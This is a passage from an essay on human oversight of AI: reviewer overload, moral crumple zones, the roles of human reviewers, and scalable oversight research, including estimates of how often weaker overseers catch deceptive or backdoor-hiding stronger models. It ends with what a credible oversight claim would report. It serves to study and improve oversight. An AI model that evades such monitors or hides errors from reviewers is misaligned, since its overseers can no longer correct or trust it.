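The legal scholar Ben Green thinks rules of this kind can do harm. In a 2022 article, he surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and argued that people can't do the oversight these policies assign them. The promise of oversight still makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable, so an agency adopts a system it would otherwise have had to reject or repair. Green would instead require the agency to justify using the algorithm at all, provide evidence that its proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before it adopts the algorithm.

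The harm such a policy does depends on what the agency would have done without it. If the promise of review persuaded the agency to adopt a bad system, the policy has made things worse. If the agency would have adopted the system anyway, reviewers who catch a third of its errors are an improvement, provided they don't overturn too many correct decisions. Green's demand for evidence makes sense in both cases, because without it nobody can tell whether the reviewers help.

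A reviewer can also end up protecting the company. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system they had little control over fails. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's account, blaming the nearest human operator protects the technology's reputation. Her examples include the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France flight 447.

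A 2018 accident in Arizona shows how hard it can be to divide the blame. One of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was looking at her phone. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was plainly at fault for looking away, but federal investigators also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little to prevent complacency.

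Reviewers of AI products can be held responsible for mistakes they had little chance to catch. If a hospital gives a doctor 30 seconds to check each AI-drafted message, any dangerous message the doctor sends will have the doctor's name on it, even though the hospital set the time limit. Holding a reviewer responsible is fair only if they had the time and information to do the job.

### What reviewers can do without catching most errors

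The law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in a 2023 article on humans in the loop that lawmakers often require a human without deciding what role the human should play. They distinguish nine roles, only one of which is correcting errors. The table lists five of them, with what each needs and how well it works as a product grows.

| Role | What it needs | Effect of growth |
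|---|---|---|
| Correct errors | A high detection rate | Weakens unless reviewers keep up |
| Keep things going when the system fails | Practised people with time to spare | Weakens unless the company pays for idle time |
| Treat people with dignity | Someone who listens and can change the outcome | Work grows with the number of people who ask |
| Take responsibility | Real control over how the system operates | One person can answer for a policy that covers many decisions |
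| Slow the process down | Power to delay | Still works, but delays affect more people |

The case for human review is strongest where reviewers don't have to find errors unaided. Someone who appeals a decision has already identified the possible error and often supplies information the software lacked. This is largely why social networks reverse so many of the moderation decisions users appeal. A reviewer who would miss most errors in a random batch of posts can recognize one when the post's author explains that the supposed insult was a quotation.

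People may also value a hearing even when it doesn't change the decision. Someone who loses a disability benefit, for example, may want a person to listen to their account. But hearings take time, and they offer little more than politeness if the listener has no power to change the outcome.

Responsibility is the easiest of these roles to extend to a large product. The head of a benefits agency can't read a million decisions but can answer for the choice of software, the error rate the agency accepts and the number of staff who hear appeals. One person can make those choices, so it is fairer to blame that person than a clerk with a full queue.

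These are good reasons for a law to require human involvement, but they don't show that a product is safe. An appeal can reverse a wrongful loan refusal, usually after some delay, but it can't undo an overdose. Where mistakes are irreversible, people have to catch errors before they cause harm, so the detection rate matters again.

### Oversight saturation

Reviewers face more pressure when AI agents give work to other agents. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call it "oversight saturation" when agents act faster and on a larger scale than their human overseers can follow. The resulting automation bias, reflexive approvals and loss of skill can be well under way before any serious failure gets through.

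Review work can surge without any new users when agents delegate to other agents. If an agent splits a request among five others, and each of those splits its part among five more, the request occupies 31 agents. If each agent needs four approvals and each approval takes a minute, a person needs just over two hours to supervise the request.

The approvals also become less informative. Suppose one agent summarises a supplier's contract and leaves out a cancellation fee, a second chooses that supplier because it looks cheapest, and a third asks a person to approve the first payment. The invoice is correct and the payment matches it, so the person approves. The error happened two steps earlier, and they had no reason to open the log of that step. Reid and colleagues call this illegibility and recommend testing for it by asking reviewers to reconstruct how finished work was produced.

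Their main remedy for saturation is to limit reviewers' load to what they can sustain at each level of risk. If the load exceeds that limit, the system has to slow down, pause less important agents or wait for more reviewers. Companies more often expect reviewers to keep up with the software instead. The limit could take away much of the speed a company wanted from agents, so it will probably hold only if someone other than the product's sales team controls it.

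Reid and colleagues also describe a way to measure how overload affects reviewers' ability to catch errors. A company has people examine past cases with ample time to establish the right answers, then counts how many of the same errors reviewers catch under their normal load. If careful examination finds 50 errors and busy reviewers catch 22, the detection rate is 44%. Giving some reviewers the same cases with more time would show how many of the other 28 errors the busy reviewers missed because they were rushed. The report is a framework based on research and conversations with industry, so it doesn't show how common saturation is.

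### AI that helps people judge AI

Many plans for supervising very capable AI rely on scalable oversight, research into ways for people to judge work they couldn't judge alone. For example, one model might criticise another's answer, or two models might argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge.

The approach has worked in some experiments. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues asked human judges questions about stories the judges were not allowed to read. The judges were right 60% of the time without help, and 88% of the time after following a debate between two models that had read the story. They had an important advantage, because the software marked which quotations came from the text. Someone judging two competing business plans has no such reliable source to check claims against.

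In 2025 Joshua Engels and colleagues studied how well oversight works as the supervised model gets stronger. They had language models of different abilities play games in which one tried to supervise the other, and rated them on the Elo scale used in chess. On that scale, a player rated 400 points higher is expected to score about 91% of the points available in a match. They also estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system rated 400 points above the original overseer when the overseer could work through a chain of increasingly capable models.

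| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of deception | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor hidden in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The estimates fell further for larger gaps in ability. These are poor odds for a safety plan that depends on catching a deceptive model, but they come from a theory fitted to four games, and no people acted as overseers. The stronger player was also trying to win, whereas a model that misreads a contract by accident isn't hiding its mistake. Help from another model should therefore work better against ordinary errors than these estimates suggest.

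Scalable oversight mainly addresses the reviewer's judgement. It could help with errors that a person recognises once they are pointed out, such as a flawed step in a proof or contradictory clauses. It can do much less when users leave out information or people disagree about standards. A second model would also lack the information to tell which David a user meant, and debate between models won't settle a disagreement between moderators who hold different standards. Scalable oversight may also fail on misconceptions that both models learned from the same sources.

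An AI critique can reduce the number of errors reviewers catch if it takes too long to read. Suppose a team has just enough time to check every answer for 3 minutes and catches 50% of the errors. With AI critiques, the team catches 80% of the errors in the answers it checks, but each check takes 6 minutes. It can now check only half the answers, and if it picks them at random, it catches 40% of all the errors. A company that uses such tools should therefore measure errors caught per hour as well as per check, and save the slower method for the riskiest answers.

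### What a credible oversight claim would report

A company that writes "humans review our AI's output" has told its customers very little. A more useful statement might read as follows:

> Last month the product gave 300,000 answers. People reviewed the riskiest 5% before release and typically spent 3 minutes on each. They caught 72 of the 100 errors that an outside auditor had planted. Experts checked a random sample of 1,000 unreviewed answers and found 14 wrong. When the review queue is longer than an hour, the product declines risky requests until reviewers catch up.

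A customer can work out from this that about 4,000 wrong answers (1.4% of 285,000) reached users without review. The sample of planted errors is small, so the reviewers' true detection rate on errors of that kind could be from about 63% to 80%. These numbers are invented, but figures like them, even unflattering ones, let a customer decide whether the product is good enough for a particular job. Each figure also rules out a different way the claim could mislead.

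| Figure | What its absence can conceal |
|---|---|
| Number of outputs and share reviewed | People see only a small part of the output |
| Time per item | Reviewers approve faster than they can read |
| Measured detection rate | Reviewers miss most of the errors they see |
| Error rate among unreviewed outputs | The model makes many confident mistakes |
| What happens when the queue is full | The product releases outputs unchecked |

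The last figure needs particular thought because stopping is not always safe. During the San Francisco power outage, Waymo's cars waited for human confirmation, as designed, and some blocked emergency vehicles. A company should be able to explain why its product's behaviour during a backlog is the less harmful choice.

Regulators already ask for some of these numbers. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish the possible error rate of their automated moderation, the median time they take to decide complaints, and how often they reverse a decision. The largest platforms must also report how many people they assign to moderation in each official EU language. These rules require more figures about social media moderation than Article 14 requires about the oversight of hiring software. But the Digital Services Act doesn't require platforms to test how many errors their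 human moderators miss.

Reid and colleagues come closest to the full list. They recommend that organisations track the age of the queue, approvals per hour, time per item, how often reviewers escalate or override, and the share of planted errors they catch. No organisation has to follow this advice. The "deployment profile" that Chatrath and colleagues propose for AI agents would report reliability, the amount of human review, its cost and the conditions under which the results hold. In their own profiles, they assume how accurate the reviewers are, so a company would have to measure that accuracy itself.

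Companies publish some figures on human oversight when it suits them. Waymo disclosed how many remote agents it has on duty but not how often its cars send them requests for help. Meta reported how many code changes its software had approved but gave no measured detection rate for the human reviewers it replaced. No company seems to publish the full set of figures for any one product, and no regulator seems to require it.

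If a company admits that its reviewers catch 72% of errors, it looks worse than a competitor that promises "full human oversight" and has never measured it, so companies have a reason not to publish their results. A rule requiring all of them to measure and publish their catch rates would remove this disadvantage. The rule would also have to specify who chooses the errors planted to test reviewers, because a company that chose its own could reach 95% by planting easy ones, such as misspelled names.
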